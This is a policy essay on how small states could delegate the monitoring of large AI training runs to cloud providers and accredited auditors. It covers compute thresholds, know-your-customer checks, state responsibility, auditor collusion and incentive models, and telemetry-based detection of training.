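# Delegating the monitoring of AI training to cloud providers and private auditors

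## What a state would delegate, and to whom

Companies train advanced AI models on thousands of specialised chips that run for weeks or months, often in data centres they don't own. Researchers have proposed international agreements under which states would report the largest of these training runs or forbid them. A state that joined such an agreement would have to report to the other members on the AI training done on its territory. The United States or China could build an agency to do this. Many smaller states employ no one who could do the work, so they would have reason to delegate it to private auditors and to cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power (the largest are called hyperscalers). A state that does this is a delegating state. A cloud provider's home government is the government of the country where the provider has its headquarters.

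No binding agreement of this kind exists, and none is close. In September 2026 President Trump rejected an industry proposal to slow the development of the most capable models, and the executive behind it conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might not be achievable (Hsiao, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the fullest treaty text so far, a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. They acknowledge that the political will for it is missing.

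The closest current proposal comes from Britain. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. One of the compact's four guardrails is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks of their models. The announcement contains no limit on training and no duty for cloud companies, and it leaves open who would appoint or pay the experts. It also offers other countries help from Britain's AI Security Institute, which may matter more than the guardrails to a government with no experts of its own. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, Britain will first have to win consensus on technical standards at the G20, reconciling American reservations with Chinese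 ambitions. A dedicated British AI law will wait until after the international talks, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

### Why governments would watch compute

Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives four reasons why a government can regulate it. Training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of chips, which nobody can buy or run unnoticed. A supplier can withhold chips from a particular customer, whereas anyone who has data or algorithms can copy them. Chips and their use are easy to measure. Finally, very few companies make the chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

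The Board also outlined a possible monitoring process. A developer would notify the host government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider would check that notice before giving the developer access to its machines. This is about the simplest form of delegation. The Board considered it technically feasible but set the politics aside.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more cautious about what can be verified at present. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, they judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about computations in each other's data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They were considering how one state could show a rival that it was following the rules. A government checking data centres on its own soil is better placed, because it can demand records under domestic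 law and send inspectors, though it must still persuade its partners that its findings are true.

### Training thresholds

A training threshold is the amount of compute above which a law or agreement imposes requirements on a training run. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order of October 2023, no longer in force, required reporting above 10^26. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would set much lower thresholds, forbidding training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for any above 10^22.

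*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calculates total computation by multiplying a chip's peak speed by the share of that speed in use, the number of seconds and the number of chips. Nvidia's H100, the unit of measurement in the draft treaty, performs at most 989 trillion operations per second. The calculations below assume that chips average 40 percent of their peak speed, unless they specify full speed. At that rate, about 3,250 H100s reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and 32,500 reach 10^26. At the low end of the scale, 16 H100s at full speed need about a week to reach 10^22. Those 16 chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so a modest company could own them.

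A compute threshold is a rough proxy for danger, and it becomes less accurate as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Some capable models also need relatively little compute to train. Heim and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein folding and took fewer than 10^23 operations. Developers can also get more out of a finished model by giving it more compute when it is used, a concern raised in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), and no limit on training compute accounts for that. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose letting regulators revise the threshold quickly, as the European Commission can. Each revision would also change the work that a state has delegated.

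### A small state with three data centres

Suppose a small state, Lorvia, hosts three data centres, each owned by a different foreign company. One holds the equivalent of 20,000 H100s and the other two hold 4,000 each. Lorvia has four officials to monitor AI training.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, Lorvia would have 120 days to submit a register of every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, and would have to update it at least every 90 days. The register would give each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they connect. Lorvia would also have to report each training run above 10^22 FLOP before it began, whoever conducted it, and hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. The four officials would therefore need to know which data centres the country hosts, who uses them, for what, and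 how much.

The workload depends mostly on the treaty's compute threshold. In a year of uninterrupted work, Lorvia's 28,000 chips could complete at most three training runs of 10^26 FLOP, 34 of 10^25, or about 35,000 of 10^22. Four people can look into 34 runs but not 35,000, so a threshold as low as 10^22 FLOP would almost force Lorvia to rely on somebody else's staff and software.

A state could also delegate monitoring to an international body instead of a private firm. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* gives governments' uneven capacity as one reason to internationalise AI governance, and finds strong benefits in internationalising the oversight of compute providers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes keeping national regimes, with usage reports from data centres, and having an international agency harmonise and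 monitor them. Under the proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), hardware operators would report their computation to agencies in their home countries and to an international office. Lorvia would not receive these reports, because it only hosts three foreign companies.

### Cloud providers and accredited auditors

The two kinds of private body have different relationships with the developers they would monitor. A cloud provider already tracks its customers' usage throughout the year in order to bill them. It also depends on those customers for revenue, and sometimes has closer ties to them. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that almost all start-ups working on advanced AI had entered into compute partnerships with the big American providers. When a hyperscaler trains its own model, there is no customer to check.

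An outside auditor inspects either the cloud provider or the AI developer. The auditor checks whether a provider's customer records are true, or whether a developer trained what it declared. Unlike the provider, the auditor is present only during the inspection, and depends on the access that the inspected company grants or the law compels.

The provider's main instrument is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, which banks already use to establish who their clients are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists what a cloud provider would have to establish: the customer's identity, its beneficial owner (the person who ultimately owns or controls it), its key personnel and the stated purpose of the work. The same paper describes a proposal by Egan and Heim, in which the provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and sets warnings at fixed fractions of the threshold, without looking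 at the customer's data or code. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about seven million H100-hours, so a warning at the halfway mark would come at three and a half million. Critics have called KYC for cloud companies incompatible with privacy law. That objection has some force against any scheme that would inspect what ordinary users ask of a model, but much less against checks on the few buyers who rent chips by the thousand. These buyers are also easier to identify. *Beyond Training* (2026) contrasts the large customers who commit to long training jobs with the many small, automated requests that finished models receive.

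Under accreditation, a public or recognised body examines a private firm's competence and its independence from the companies it would inspect, approves the firm for a defined task, and can withdraw the approval. The task needs a clear definition because a firm that is good at reconciling invoices may be no good at reading training code. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a scheme in which cloud providers would report each customer's total compute twice a year to the US export-control bureau or to accredited auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill of July 2026, also includes independent audits of AI developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In Lorvia, four officials may find judging the auditors no easier than judging the data centres. They could recognise auditors whom a larger state has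 approved, but would then depend on that state's judgement.

### Five monitoring tasks

Monitoring consists of registering sites, identifying users, measuring use, verifying reports and deciding on sanctions. Lorvia could delegate some of these tasks almost entirely, some partly, and one hardly at all.

Owners can do most of the paperwork for registering sites, since they know what they have installed. But they cannot report sites they do not own, and a cluster just above the 16-chip limit fits in an ordinary server room. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find hidden chips through supply-chain records, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Much of that requires state powers, so Lorvia could delegate maintaining the register but would have to search for hidden chips itself.

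The cloud provider is the natural party to identify users, because it holds the contract and takes payment. Lorvia would give the provider access to its company registers and specify how far up a chain of shell companies the provider must look.

The provider would also measure use, because the usage data are on its systems. How reliably those data distinguish training from other work is a separate technical question. But each provider can measure only the computing done on its own chips. If a developer rents 4,000 chips from each of Lorvia's three companies for 40 days and trains one model across all of them, each company counts about 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well below a threshold of 10^25, but the total is 1.6 × 10^25. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread training over distant sites with little loss of efficiency. If that assumption holds, someone has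 to receive all three reports and add them up. Four officials could do that with a spreadsheet if the companies record the customer under the same name.

A provider cannot credibly verify its own reports, so this task would go to the accredited auditor, who compares the declared totals with billing records and with the logs of which customer had which machines. States have hired private inspectors on similar terms for ships and customs. If Lorvia hands over this task entirely, it cannot know whether the auditor did the work. The usual safeguard is a back-check, in which a second party repeats a sample of the inspections to test whether the first report was true. Lorvia's officials could do a few back-checks themselves, or at least choose the sample.

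The case for delegation is weakest for decisions on sanctions. In the UN Board's sketch, the provider refuses machines to a developer whose notice fails the check, and a contract can allow it to cut off a customer. But finding that someone has broken the law, and imposing a fine or closure that can be appealed in court, requires public authority. A hyperscaler that trains its own models would also have a commercial conflict of interest, because it would be judging its competitors.

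### Who answers for a missed training run

Lorvia would normally still be responsible for the result of work it had delegated. The starting point in international law is Article 5 of the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, which Viñuales and Hailes discuss in their commentary *Article 5* (2026). Where a state's law empowers a private body "to exercise elements of the governmental authority", the body's conduct in that capacity counts as the state's own, even when the body exceeds its instructions. Maddocks explains that the rule is meant to prevent a state from avoiding responsibility by privatising or outsourcing the functions of its own organs.

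An accredited auditor with a statutory right to enter data centres fits Article 5 well. A cloud company that checks its own customers is a weaker fit, because its checks may be only private bookkeeping, and a private firm's conduct is generally not attributed to the state.

That gap would do little to excuse Lorvia, because the treaty duty binds the state directly. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party "shall report any training run" above the lower threshold by any entity in its jurisdiction. If a provider overlooks such a run and Lorvia therefore fails to report it, Lorvia has broken the article. The duty is weaker for clusters too small for the register. There, the same draft requires parties only to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and aggregation of chips, so a state that had hired and supervised a competent monitor could argue that it had complied, even if one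 illegal cluster went undetected.

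## What theory predicts about hired monitors

Lorvia would remain responsible for a training run that its hired monitor missed or hid, so it needs to know when a monitor is likely to report the truth. Lawyers, economists and political scientists have studied this question since the 1980s, mostly with accountants, factory foremen and certification firms in mind. Much of their reasoning also applies to data centres. They gave less thought to monitors that also answer to a foreign government, so their reasoning has to be extended to cover them.

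### Gatekeepers

When a company commits fraud, the law can punish both the company and the accountant who approved its books. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman 1986) asks when the law should punish third parties like the accountant, which Kraakman called gatekeeper liability. It applies to private parties who neither commit the misconduct nor chiefly profit from it, but who could disrupt it by refusing to cooperate.

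A cloud provider fits this definition well, since it can refuse to rent out its chips. An accredited auditor has no direct way to stop a training run, so it becomes a gatekeeper only if the law makes its certificate a condition of training. Otherwise it can only write a report that somebody else has to act on.

A provider's refusal to serve a customer works only if the customer can't go elsewhere. Suppose Lorvia's largest provider turns a developer away, and the developer rents the same chips from a company across the border that checks its customers less carefully. The first provider has lost business without preventing anything. If it expects this, it has a reason not to look closely at its customers. How well gatekeeper rules for compute work therefore depends on how many other countries impose them.

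The predictions also depend on how gatekeepers fit together. *Multiple Gatekeepers* criticises earlier work for assuming a single gatekeeper, when lawyers, bankers and accountants usually work on the same transaction and form a web of protection. That web can still leave gaps between gatekeepers. If a developer split a training run across Lorvia's three data centres, punishing providers for their own errors would not address the problem, because no provider would have made an error.

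Legal scholars disagree about how often gatekeeper liability is justified. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that it is justified only where, alongside the direct liability of companies and individuals, it deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives, and that this is very hard to establish. Lorvia may have an easier case than most, because a developer that breaks the rules could be a shell company with no assets in the country, whereas the provider owns a large building there. *The New Gatekeepers* describes a related development in which regulators require firms to inspect their business partners and punish violations themselves. This is a promising tool for regulators with few resources, but if they design it badly, it also gives private firms a good deal of authority without accountability.

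### Collusion between the monitor and the monitored

Liability may not be enough if the monitor can make a deal with the party it monitors. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, modelled a hierarchy of a principal, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who sees something about the agent's effort that the principal cannot. In his main example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The principal knows only that the parts have arrived, while an engineer inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty.

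If the principal can observe every payment, he can easily solve the problem by paying the engineer a fixed salary whatever the report says. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, so the principal can base the worker's pay on the report. The principal knows as much as if he had inspected the sample himself, at the cost of one salary.

Now suppose the worker can secretly reward the engineer. A bad report would cost the worker money, so the worker will pay to avoid one, and giving a good report costs the engineer nothing. Paying the engineer more for bad reports doesn't help in this example, because the two will choose whichever report brings in the most money overall and split it. The principal, who could learn everything cheaply before, now can't learn anything at any price, so he gains nothing by hiring an engineer.

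Tirole pointed out that this is an extreme case. A principal who can observe something else correlated with the truth can tie the supervisor's pay to it and recover some of the information. Lorvia's best candidate is probably metered electricity use. If an auditor reported that a hall full of chips stood idle in a month when it drew full power, the meter reading would cast doubt on the report.

Tirole expected most of these secret rewards to be non-monetary, and he cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers. In AI auditing, the reward might be a later consulting contract or a job. Long relationships make these deals easier to enforce, and Tirole used this to explain why organizations hire outside consultants and move civil servants from post to post. Lorvia can rotate its auditors in the same way, but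 not a cloud provider, whose relationship with its biggest customers may last for years.

Tirole also thought that the risk of collusion explains why organisations rely on impersonal rules. A supervisor with no discretion can offer little in return for a bribe. This favours automatic warnings at fixed fractions of the training threshold over requiring the provider to report whatever it finds suspicious.

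A monitor can also take payment for not looking. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) distinguished an agreement to misreport what the supervisor has found from an agreement, made beforehand, that the supervisor will stop looking. They found that the principal can ignore the second kind if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. This is probably true of a cloud provider, which already has the usage data. But looking is expensive for an auditor who has to travel to the site and read training code. An auditor who never looked can truthfully report finding nothing, so Lorvia would have to require evidence of the work as well as a conclusion.

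### Intermediaries and the forms of capture

Political scientists describe the same arrangement more generally. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) models a regulator that acts on a target through an intermediary, which may be a company, a charity, a public agency or another state. Regulators use intermediaries to supply what they lack themselves, which may be expertise, independence, legitimacy or the capacity to do the work.

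Lorvia needs all of these and is unlikely to find them in a single monitor. A hyperscaler has the expertise and the staff but is not independent of its customers. An auditor may be more independent but know less. Legitimacy depends on the audience. The same report from an American company might be accepted in Washington and dismissed in Beijing.

Abbott and colleagues define capture broadly, as one party dominating another in a way that restricts the second party's freedom to do its job. In the familiar case, a target dominates its regulator. A target can also dominate the intermediary, which is easier when there are several to choose from, because it needs to win over only one. The intermediary can also dominate the regulator. Inspection firms, for example, prefer checking documents to visiting sites because it is cheaper and more consistent, so they press for rules that let companies show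 compliance through documents. Four officials who have never inspected a data centre might well accept an auditor's advice that reconciling invoices is enough.

Finally, the regulator can dominate the intermediary, sometimes to create the illusion of action. Lorvia's treaty partners should worry about this, because a state that wants to attract data centres has a motive to hire a monitor that finds nothing, and an impressive accreditation scheme would help to hide that motive. Theories of delegation usually assume that the principal wants the truth, but other members of an agreement could not take this for granted.

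If a second body accredits the auditors, somebody must vouch for that body too, and Abbott and colleagues acknowledge the risk of an infinite regress. Accreditation also doesn't guarantee a good inspection. In 2012 a fire killed workers at a factory in Karachi that accredited private auditors had recently certified. *Enriching the RIT Framework* (2017), a companion article by Abbott and colleagues, emphasises how intermediaries are selected, and by whom. For Lorvia, the choice of auditor may matter more than the wording of the auditor's instructions.

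### The governor's dilemma

In *Competence versus control*, Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl see the monitor's power as a more fundamental problem than its superior knowledge, which economists usually emphasize. An intermediary with expertise, credibility or operational capacity has leverage because it can greatly benefit whoever governs through it, and can also cause them a lot of trouble. Tighter control limits what the intermediary can do and makes the policy more likely to fail, but a governor who leaves a competent intermediary free to work may lose control. The four call this the governor's dilemma.

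Suppose Lorvia has two candidates. One is a local accounting firm that depends on government work and will follow any instruction. It can add up invoices but can't tell whether somebody has edited a usage log. The other is the hyperscaler that owns the largest data centre and could spot an edited log in minutes. That company also controls 20,000 of the country's 28,000 chips. If Lorvia closed the site as a punishment, it would lose 71 percent of its computing capacity, along with the jobs and tax revenue. Both sides know this, so threatening to close the site would do little to deter the company.

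The dilemma is worst for a state without expertise. The United States could hire a weak but obedient contractor and make up the difference with its own engineers, but Lorvia has no engineers to add. Controlling a contractor also takes expertise, because an official who can't read a training log can't tell a careful report from a careless one. The lack of knowledge that makes Lorvia hire a monitor therefore also prevents it from judging the monitor's work. If the arrangement goes wrong, a larger state can take the task back, but Lorvia would have nobody to do it.

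Lorvia still has some options, because some forms of control need very little expertise. Four officials can draw lots to decide which auditor visits which site. They can also send two auditors to the same site separately and compare their reports. If the reports disagree, Lorvia learns that something is wrong without reading any code, though it will still need help to find out who is right.

### Regulatory markets

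The strongest case for delegation is that private firms will monitor AI training better than governments could. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments choose the outcomes they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require companies to hire one. Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works for Anthropic, an AI developer that the scheme could cover.

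Companies could choose their regulator and switch at will. The regulators would compete on cost and convenience but, in principle, not on strictness, because each would have to meet the government's standard to keep its licence. For self-driving cars, the standard might be a maximum accident rate. The government would measure the accident rate among each regulator's clients and suspend or revoke the regulator's licence if the rate exceeded the maximum.

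Hadfield and Clark expect private regulation of AI to work for several reasons. Overseeing AI will take new technology, and they think private investors are much more likely than civil servants to fund risky attempts to build it. Engineers who know the systems could found monitoring firms instead of joining a ministry. A government would supervise perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand AI companies, and each regulator would have an incentive to expose a rival that cheats.

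The argument is especially attractive for small states. Several governments could each license the same private regulator, and Hadfield and Clark say that a poorer country could free-ride on the oversight of richer ones. A firm that had already invested in tools and staff to win a licence in a larger market could also work for Lorvia. Lorvia would keep the right to refuse that firm, a right it would lose if it handed monitoring to an international body with binding powers.

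The main objection is that monitoring firms will compete by being lenient. Developers want a cheap inspection that finds nothing, and a firm that offers one will gain customers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises this objection to recent American proposals for licensed verifiers, under which developers would typically choose and pay the firms that certify them. More competitors can make the problem worse, because a developer needs only one lenient auditor. If each of five auditors independently has a 10 percent chance of being willing to overlook a violation, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one is willing.

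Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators might help their clients cheat, so they say governments must check the results and be ready to revoke licences. They cite two failures of oversight. Credit rating agencies faced no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis and were shielded from liability for errors, and the American aviation regulator's supervision of Boeing was underfunded before the 737 MAX crashes. They also concede that governments would still need their own technical experts, and that competition is hard to sustain when only two or three companies develop a given type of AI. Very few developers train models above 10^26 FLOP, so monitors of the largest runs would have few customers. A low training threshold would bring in more.

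I think the reply works less well for training runs than for cars, because the outcome of a training run is hard to see, whereas anyone can count car accidents.

If a monitor reports no illegal training runs, the government cannot tell from that record alone whether the monitor is excellent or useless. For some settings, Hadfield and Clark suggest stress tests in which the government tries to defeat a regulator's procedures. Lorvia could do this by renting chips through a front company, exceeding the threshold without giving notice, and seeing whether anyone reports it. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a test run of 10^22 FLOP would cost about $14,000 and one of 10^25 FLOP about $14 million, so Lorvia could afford the test only if the threshold were low.

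### When a false report pays

A simple inequality shows what a threat of revocation has to achieve. Suppose an auditor discovers an undeclared training run. If it reports the run, it loses business worth b, because the developer will hire somebody else. If it shades the report, it keeps that business but has a probability p of detection. Detection brings a fine F and the loss of other business worth V. The expected cost of shading is therefore p(F + V), and an auditor that cares only about money will shade its report when:

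b > p(F + V)

Suppose b is $200,000, F is $1 million and V is $2 million. If p is 5 percent, the expected loss from shading a report is $150,000, which is less than b, so the monitor does better by shading. If p is 10 percent, the expected loss rises to $300,000 and the monitor does better by reporting honestly. The break-even point is about 6.7 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a state doesn't have to catch most false reports if the penalties are large enough.

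The probability of detection, p, is the share of inspections the state repeats multiplied by the share of false reports that those back-checks uncover. If Lorvia repeats 10 percent of inspections and its officials recognise half of the false reports they recheck, p is only 5 percent. An expert agency that repeated as many inspections and recognised nine in ten would reach 9 percent, enough to make honest reporting more profitable than false reporting. The difference illustrates the governor's dilemma. Lorvia can compensate by paying for more repeat inspections.

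The value of other business, V, depends on who the customers are. *Market Lessons For Gatekeepers* argues that contracts alone often give certifiers enough reason to be accurate, although markets can fail. This makes sense when buyers use a certificate to judge a product, because they will stop trusting a certifier that lies. But a developer that has to buy an audit may prefer an auditor with a reputation for missing things. In that case V comes mainly from the licence, and a scandal will reduce it little unless governments act.

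Mutual recognition could greatly increase V. If Lorvia's auditor also works in 30 other countries, and all of them would drop it after a proven false report, V might be $20 million instead of $2 million. Honesty would then be more profitable than a false report at any detection rate above about 1 percent. But the other countries would have to believe Lorvia's four officials over a well-known international firm.

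Eckstein and Shapira argue in *Compliance Gatekeepers* that outside compliance experts need to face a meaningful threat of liability, or at least more transparency, before authorities give companies credit for hiring them. A fine that nobody expects to pay adds nothing to F. But Cunningham warns in *Beyond Liability* that heavy liability can drive good firms away, and he proposes rewarding gatekeepers that do their job well. With a reward R for a correct adverse report, shading is profitable only when b > R + p(F + V). In the 5 percent case, any reward above $50,000 makes honest reporting more profitable than shading. The danger is that auditors will report violations that didn't happen, so someone would have to verify the findings before paying.

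The inequality is too optimistic in at least two ways. One is that b counts only the lost business, while the developer in Tirole's model can also offer a secret payment. At a detection rate of 10 percent, honesty leaves the auditor only $100,000 better off, and a developer with a $14 million training run at stake could easily offer more. To deter the auditor from accepting secret payments of up to $14 million, F + V would have to exceed $142 million, far more than a small auditing firm could pay. Lorvia would need to raise the detection rate or threaten the developer, as well as the auditor, with a large penalty.

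The other concerns auditors that have already cheated. Suppose V comes from a separate line of business, and the auditor would pay the fine only once, however many reports were false. If the state has a 10 percent chance of detecting each false report, ten of them bring in $2 million, and the expected loss is about $1.95 million. Shading is then profitable, although it wouldn't be for a single report. If the auditor is fined for each false report that the state detects, the expected loss rises to about $2.3 million, and shading is no longer profitable.

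In another respect the inequality is too pessimistic. Many auditors have professional standards and would report a violation even at a loss, and a cautious firm may refuse to risk its licence even when the expected gain is positive. Economists have since run field experiments on how much this matters.

### A monitor with two masters

So far the monitor has answered to one government. A foreign cloud provider also answers to its home government, which may not want Lorvia to learn about a particular run. The customer might be a defence contractor, for example, or a national champion in a race with a rival state. Let H be the penalty that the home government can impose for disclosure, and h the probability that it does so. An honest report now costs b + hH, so shading pays when:

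b + hH > p(F + V)

In the 10 percent case, an honest report cost the provider less than a false one. That reverses if the home government has a 50 percent chance of imposing a $10 million penalty for an honest report, which then costs $5.2 million in expectation, while a false one still costs $300,000. More inspections can't close this gap, because the provider would lose only $3 million even if Lorvia caught every false report.

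The two probabilities are also unequal. Lorvia has to work to discover a false report, but the home government may simply read an honest one, since Lorvia would pass its findings to the other members of the agreement. The home government can probably impose heavier penalties too, because it can threaten the provider's headquarters, executives and largest contracts, while Lorvia can threaten the provider's business in Lorvia.

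A second master can also encourage honest reporting. If the home government wants strict enforcement, it will punish false reports, which adds to the provider's expected loss from shading. In the 5 percent case, where shading was profitable, an additional 1 percent chance of a $10 million penalty raises the expected loss from $150,000 to $250,000, and the provider reports honestly. The same company might therefore monitor a customer from a rival country reliably but a customer close to its own government unreliably. Lorvia could learn very little about how the company monitors the second kind of customer from a good record on the first.

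### Conflict of interest, capture and divided loyalty

A false report looks the same whatever caused it, but the remedy depends on the cause.

An auditor has a conflict of interest when an honest report would cost it money. The remedy is to separate its income from its findings. Lorvia could charge every data centre a levy, assign auditors by lot and pay them a fixed fee. This would bring b close to zero, so even a small chance of detection would be enough to keep auditors honest, as long as nobody was making secret payments. The same arrangement wouldn't work for a cloud provider, whose income is its customers' rent, so Lorvia would have to rely on the auditor's checks.

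Capture can develop even when a monitor's fees give it no reason to favor the operator. An auditor who visits the same site for six years may come to see its problems as the operator does, and may hope to work there one day. The same may happen to Lorvia's officials, who would then order fewer back-checks and forgive more mistakes. A fixed fee does not address this. Rotation, a waiting period before a monitor can take a job with a company it inspected, and occasional reviews by treaty partners are better suited to preventing it.

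Divided loyalty is a separate problem, because a monitor that is well paid, newly appointed and competent may still be under orders from another government. Rotating among three auditors from the same country wouldn't help, since all three would answer to the same foreign government. Lorvia could instead choose an auditor whose home government has no stake in the customer, or send two from rival countries and require both to sign the report. It could also read the electricity meters itself. It has much less choice of cloud providers, and would have to negotiate with their home governments for a promise not to punish accurate reports.

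## What cloud providers can see of AI training

Even a loyal and honest provider can report only what it observes, and cloud providers generally promise not to look at their customers' code or data. But they know which chips each customer rents and for how long, how much data moves between the chips, and how much power the machines draw. Since 2023, researchers have been working out what providers can infer about AI training from this information.

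### The original proposals

Microsoft had already called for KYC checks in AI. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) worked out how the checks could operate. Egan and Heim wanted the US government to set a threshold near the amount of compute used to train the leading models of the time, so that only a handful of customers would exceed it. They suggested setting the chip-hour warnings at 50 and 80 percent of that threshold. A customer who reached the threshold would have to pass the identity checks or lose access.

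The provider would also have to look for one organisation posing as several customers, and find out who was using chips that a customer had sublet. It would report anyone who fitted a high-risk profile, for example because their source of money was unclear or they wanted far more compute than a leading model needs.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a wider role for providers. They would protect models from theft (as "securer"), record who used how much compute ("record keeper"), check that customers' declarations were true ("verifier"), and cut off customers who broke the rules ("enforcer"). The paper draws on interviews with six commercial providers, and it rates keeping records and closing accounts as highly feasible because providers already do both. It concludes that providers could probably recognise large training runs and estimate their size.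 But a provider couldn't confirm which data a customer had trained on, or whether the customer had run a particular safety test, without reading code or data. Lorvia could therefore ask a provider to help enforce a limit on the amount of training, but not a rule about its content.

Governments have built little of this. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the American, European and British approaches all relied on compute figures reported by developers, with no independent technical means of verifying them. Researchers have made more progress, mainly on recognising training from the outside.

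### Billing records and chip-hours

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer has used. The provider's billing system already records most of the data needed: the type and number of chips and the hours of use. A customer can give a false name but would find it hard to falsify the hours, because the provider controls the machines and wants to be paid for their use.

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s from one of Lorvia's data centres for 30 days. At full speed, the chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, which is the most the customer could have used. At 40 percent utilisation, they would perform about 1.0 × 10^24. This lower figure is a guess, which the provider can improve by measuring how busy the chips were.

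Neither figure shows what the customer used the compute for. A total of 10^24 FLOP could be one training run, ten smaller runs, or a month of answering users' questions. Even a customer who trains only one model uses more compute than the final run requires, because developers try out designs first. Egan and Heim estimated that total use could be two to four times the compute of the final run. A provider that treats a customer's total as a single run will therefore report too many customers, but won't miss a large run on its own machines.

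A customer could stay below the threshold at two providers by training a model partly at one and then moving the unfinished model to the other. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend recording the rate at which a customer uses compute as well as the total.

Cloud providers can recognize the largest training runs from the size of the order alone. Heim and Egan (2023) calculated in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department, that a run of 10^26 operations in 60 days would need at least 48,000 H100s and cost about $350 million at the cloud prices of the time. Even a customer who wanted more than 512 chips usually had to negotiate with the provider. Order size doesn't help identify runs at a threshold of 10^22 operations, because 16 chips are enough for such a run and many other orders are that size.

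### Network traffic and power

Cloud providers can use network traffic to help distinguish training from inference, the use of a finished model. They can see the traffic's volume, timing and destination without reading its contents. During training, thousands of chips repeatedly exchange updates to the same model, so traffic between them is heavy and tends to follow a regular rhythm, and little of it leaves the cluster. During inference, the model continually sends small answers to many different internet addresses, usually fewer at night.

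The layout of the cluster is another clue. Serving a million users may take more chips than training the model, but the provider can spread copies of the model over many small groups of machines. Training usually needs fast links across the whole cluster, and the customer has to request those links when ordering.

Power consumption is easier to measure but reveals less. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates it as good enough now for detecting large clusters, but not for distinguishing AI from climate simulation or other heavy computing. Small training runs are also hard to detect at a large site. BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training. Lorvia's biggest data centre holds 20,000 H100s, which at full power of about 700 watts each would use about 336,000 kilowatt-hours a day. A training run like BLOOM's would add about 1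 percent to that, which an official reading the site's electricity meter would probably miss.

### Recognising training from chip telemetry

Workload classification combines signals like these to identify what a customer's chips are doing. In one promising early study, a classifier built on more than 3,000 workloads from a computing cluster at MIT distinguished between AI workloads of ten designs with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warned that such results might not carry over to a commercial cloud, because the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to deceive them. Even a 5 percent error rate could also be too high if every error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

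The most thorough test since then is in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). It covered 162 workloads on nine models of Nvidia chip from four hardware generations, ranging from a laptop graphics chip to the B200, a data-centre chip newer than the H100. The machines had one to eight chips each. Of the 1,404 runs, which took about 117 chip-hours in total, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, video rendering or cryptocurrency mining. Almost half of the training runs were disguised.

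Every second, the researchers recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip was. Taking these readings doesn't slow the customer's work. A more detailed profiling tool that other researchers have used makes the work take at least 13 times as long, so no provider could leave it running.

The researchers cut the readings into short stretches, usually of 30 seconds, and calculated 166 statistics for each. They fed these to a random forest, a program that combines the votes of 400 decision trees. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, recognising 98.9 percent of training and mistaking 3.06 percent of other work for training. Stretches of only five seconds worked almost as well. When the researchers left one type of chip out of the data used to build the classifier and then tested it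 on that type, accuracy on undisguised work was still above 99 percent, so a provider might not have to rebuild the classifier for each new generation of hardware.

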